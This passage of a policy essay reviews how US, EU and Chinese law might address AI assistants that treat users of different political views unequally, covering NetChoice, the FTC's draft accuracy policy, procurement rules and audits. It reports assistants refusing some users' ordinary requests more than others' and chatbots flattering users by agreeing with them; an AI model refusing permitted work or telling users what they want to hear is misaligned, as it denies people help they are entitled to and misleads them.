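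*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Texas and Florida laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. Most of the justices agreed that a platform makes protected editorial choices when it selects and ranks posts under its own standards, and that the government can't "un-bias" the result. But the Court didn't strike down either law, and sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. It also left open how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without applying the platform's own standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company is still expressing itself when it leaves such decisions to an AI tool.

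Depending on how those questions are resolved, unintended differences in which users an assistant refuses might get less constitutional protection than an intended slant. A developer that deliberately built a conservative assistant would be making an editorial choice much like a newspaper's. A pattern of refusals that a model picked up in training without its developer's knowledge is harder to see as a message.

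Lower courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects computer-generated answers. In 2014 a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit by pro-democracy activists against the Chinese search engine Baidu, ruling that the First Amendment protected Baidu's choice to leave their material out of its results. In a 2025 case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at that early stage that a Character.AI chatbot's output was speech.

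### What the American government buys

The government has more freedom to set standards for products it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. It must also be politically neutral, so developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order lists ideas it treats as objectionable, including critical race theory and systemic racism. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF concede that the order may be lawful for the government's own purchases, but argue that applying the same list to products sold to the public would be plain viewpoint discrimination.

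The White House budget office's December 2025 guidance tells agencies to write these principles into contracts and ask vendors for documents describing their models. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the FDD, a national-security think tank, objects that agencies still can't inspect the data behind a model or tell which sources shaped an answer.

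An assistant that treated sides equally but users unequally could probably satisfy the order, because nobody would have built in a partisan judgment on purpose. Vendors may also show compliance by disclosing the model's system prompt, but the model might be trained in ways that lead it to depart from a prompt calling for even-handedness. An agency could address this by adding a test with paired users to its contracts. The requirement would cover only federal purchases, but a vendor that fixed the unequal treatment would probably fix it for its other customers too.

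### The FTC's theory of deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, has proposed a policy that would affect assistants sold to the public. It announced the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026) on July 1, 2026, after a 2–0 vote. The statement was still a proposal at the end of August, a month after the deadline for comments, and the FTC doesn't appear to have adopted it since. Even a final version wouldn't have the force of law, according to the law firm ZwillGen, but it would show how the FTC plans to enforce the existing ban on deceptive practices.

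The FTC reasons that a company deceives people if it secretly steers its assistant's answers toward an ideological goal, because companies present their assistants as accurate and useful, and people rely on this and mostly accept the answers. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that errors caused by the limits of the technology generally wouldn't count as deception, and that a company could protect itself with a disclosure too prominent to miss. According to an extract in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the disclosure would have to make clear that the company puts other objectives ahead of "those consumers requested or would otherwise expect".

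That wording suits advocacy requests well. If a conservative asks for the best case for gun control and an assistant gives him a weak one because of his politics, it isn't pursuing the objective he set. Under the draft, a one-sided essay also wouldn't necessarily count as deceptive. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, the draft allows for the possibility that users may want an assistant to put another goal, such as entertainment, ahead of accuracy.

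But Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that the draft is aimed at companies that steer answers intentionally. Nobody is known to have intended GPT-3.5's pattern of refusals, and an open refusal is also less deceptive than a slanted answer. The policy would most plausibly apply to a company that knew its assistant gave one party's voters worse help and concealed it.

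Groups that usually disagree with one another oppose the FTC's draft policy statement. The ACLU (2026) objects that it could hold companies liable for trying to comply with state laws against discrimination. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which promotes free enterprise, argues that it violates the First Amendment. The libertarian Cato Institute dislikes such state laws, as the FTC does, but warns in *Public Comment re* that the agency would be deciding which political views are deceptive. In *CFA Letter to FTC Regarding Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America asks the agency to withdraw the whole draft.

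Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF also dispute the FTC's claim about what consumers expect. The FTC cites no survey or complaint data to support it, and in its own footnotes it quotes companies making different promises. xAI sells Grok as "truth-seeking" and unfiltered, while Anthropic sells Claude as safe, accurate and secure. The groups compare the policy to telling a newspaper to change its editorial practices or carry a warning about its ideology.

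FDD, by contrast, calls the draft an important step but wants it to also require assistants to tell users when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by a hostile government. It reasons that people can't judge an influence they don't know about. That is also the best argument for applying consumer law to hidden differences in how assistants treat users.

The FTC could apply that law more narrowly, without the new policy. It has already acted against false claims about an AI-detection tool's accuracy and a chatbot's ability to replace a lawyer. If a developer advertised that its assistant gives everyone the same political help, and its own tests showed otherwise, the FTC could treat the advertisement as an ordinary false claim. It would have to compare the company's promise with its product, without deciding which political answers were correct.

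### Europe regulates messages, China mandates a viewpoint

The European Union's 2024 regulation on political advertising requires labels that show who paid for an advertisement. Advertisers need people's explicit consent to use their personal data for targeting, and may not profile them using sensitive data such as political opinions. The regulation covers messages from political actors and messages designed to influence votes or laws, normally ones that someone paid for or produced for a campaign. An assistant's answer to a private request will rarely count as political advertising, and a refusal contains no political message to label.

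The EU's AI Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*) requires chatbots to tell people they are dealing with a machine, and requires AI-made text and images to carry a mark. Users would not learn from either disclosure that someone with different politics got a better answer. The Act also bans manipulation that seriously distorts people's behaviour and causes significant harm, but refusing to write an essay falls far short of that.

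One refusal is trivial, but millions that follow the same pattern might not be. *Collective societal risks*, by Sweden's trade board, Kommerskollegium, argues that EU market rules struggle to address this kind of harm, which builds up from lawful activity. European data-protection law may come closest to addressing the problem, because it treats political opinions as sensitive and restricts how companies store and use them. It could stop an assistant from keeping a political profile of a user, but it doesn't require the assistant to answer users equally.

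China's 2023 rules for generative AI services require output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. A 2024 technical standard turns these rules into tests. Developers must assemble at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. They must assemble another 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those.

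The second limit shows that a government can punish excessive refusals and still enforce a single viewpoint. The Chinese rules also forbid discrimination on several grounds, including ethnicity, belief and sex, but they don't mention political opinion, so it's unclear whether they would cover an assistant that refused some users more than others based on their political opinions. An assistant that refused to make the case for multiparty elections to anyone would treat its users equally, so equal treatment is worth much less without the freedom to hear both sides.

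A government that controls its own press can also influence what assistants tell people abroad, without regulating those assistants. FDD cites 2026 research in *Nature* which found that language models give more favourable coverage to countries with little press freedom.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Would it catch unequal treatment of users? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of balance | Only if it also tilted the totals for each side | Officials decide what counts as balanced |
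| Duty not to discriminate by political views | Yes | Developers comply by refusing everyone |
| Disclosure of personalization | Partly | Users ignore it, or trust an incomplete account |
| Independent audits with matched users | Yes, on the topics tested | Developers train for the test |
| Competition between assistants | No, but a refused user can go elsewhere | Companies compete to agree with their users |

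A duty not to discriminate fits the problem much better than a duty of balance. Federal civil-rights law doesn't protect customers from discrimination based on their politics, but some local laws do, including those in Washington, D.C., and Seattle. Courts would have to decide whether such laws cover an AI assistant.

The duty might also be easier to defend in court. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that Colorado couldn't make a website designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples, since she objected to the message and was willing to serve gay customers in other ways. A developer whose assistant writes the case for gun control for a liberal but refuses to write it for a conservative doesn't object to the message. The developer could reply that deciding what to tell each audience is also an editorial choice, and the Baidu ruling suggests that some judges would agree.

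A duty of even-handedness would need exceptions, for example when a user who has praised a violent group asks for a recruitment leaflet. Someone would have to decide which differences in treatment are reasonable. Developers could avoid disputes over those decisions by refusing all political requests, just as cautious stations avoided controversy under the fairness doctrine. A law could discourage this by requiring developers to publish their refusal rates.

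A disclosure rule is more likely to survive in court if it requires only facts. The Supreme Court generally lets the government require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements about a product, and a notice such as "This answer used your saved political views" would seem to qualify. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, argues that making companies admit to ideological bias, as the FTC's draft invites them to do, would be compelled speech. A factual notice would show when an assistant had used a stored profile, but not when the model had guessed the user's politics from the wording of the request.

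Governments could also require developers to publish their system prompts. In a 2026 study cited by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, 89% of participants supported at least some openness about these prompts. The text already exists, so publishing it wouldn't force a company to take a position. Publication would reveal an instruction to favour one party's supporters, but not a preference the model had learned in training.

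Audits with matched users would catch a learned preference, and outsiders have already run small ones. But the three groups warn that many tests of AI systems don't measure what they are supposed to, and they doubt that the government could yet lawfully require companies to publish scores. They suggest using test results to back up claims that developers already make. A more modest law could stop companies from banning researchers' accounts for posing as users with different politics.

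Competition helps a user who notices a refusal and tries another assistant. If two assistants each independently refused 20% of uncongenial requests, both would refuse the same request only 4% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because developers train their models in similar ways and the same requests tend to cause trouble. Competition helps less when the answer is weak, because a user who doesn't notice has no reason to switch. He may even prefer the weak answer. People in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues considered chatbots that agreed with them unbiased, so companies could win customers by making their assistants more agreeable.

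### Who would hold the power

Officials could abuse any of these powers, including the apparently technical ones. Suppose a regulator compares the quality of an assistant's answers to liberals and conservatives on 150 topics, and the assistant treats both groups the same. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, chance would produce about four topics on which conservatives seemed to get worse answers and about four on which liberals did. An official who looked only for mistreated conservatives would have a 98% chance of finding at least one example. The regulator should therefore have to publish the topics, the threshold and the method before the test, and report every result afterwards.

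The FTC's critics have reasons to fear selective enforcement. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has used its powers in other cases that address conservative grievances, including one against a transgender health nonprofit. Techdirt, a site critical of the agency, notes that this lawsuit came a month after a federal court found that the FTC's investigation violated the First Amendment. A later administration could use the same theory against different views. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF give the example of an FTC that declares a model's answers on climate or vaccines deceptive. The agency might not need to sue, because a company under threat may change its assistant to avoid a dispute.

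Leaving everything to the companies is also risky. Fox News' *Researchers discover AI can influence opinions on politics* describes assistants as products of hidden design choices that affect how people think. A company could favour one party's voters for political or commercial reasons, or fail to notice that its assistant was doing so. The First Amendment would restrain a government that tried this, but not a company. Customers can't vote out the company's managers or compare their answers with those given to strangers.

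Outside testing addresses that concern without giving officials authority over the answers. It would work better if developers kept old versions available to qualified researchers for a few years. Timoneda's comparison of two Grok releases, for example, can't be repeated because the older one is gone. A law could require developers to keep old versions available without mentioning politics, though this would cost them money. Universities or an independent body would be a safer choice to decide which researchers qualify than an agency whose leaders answer to the president.
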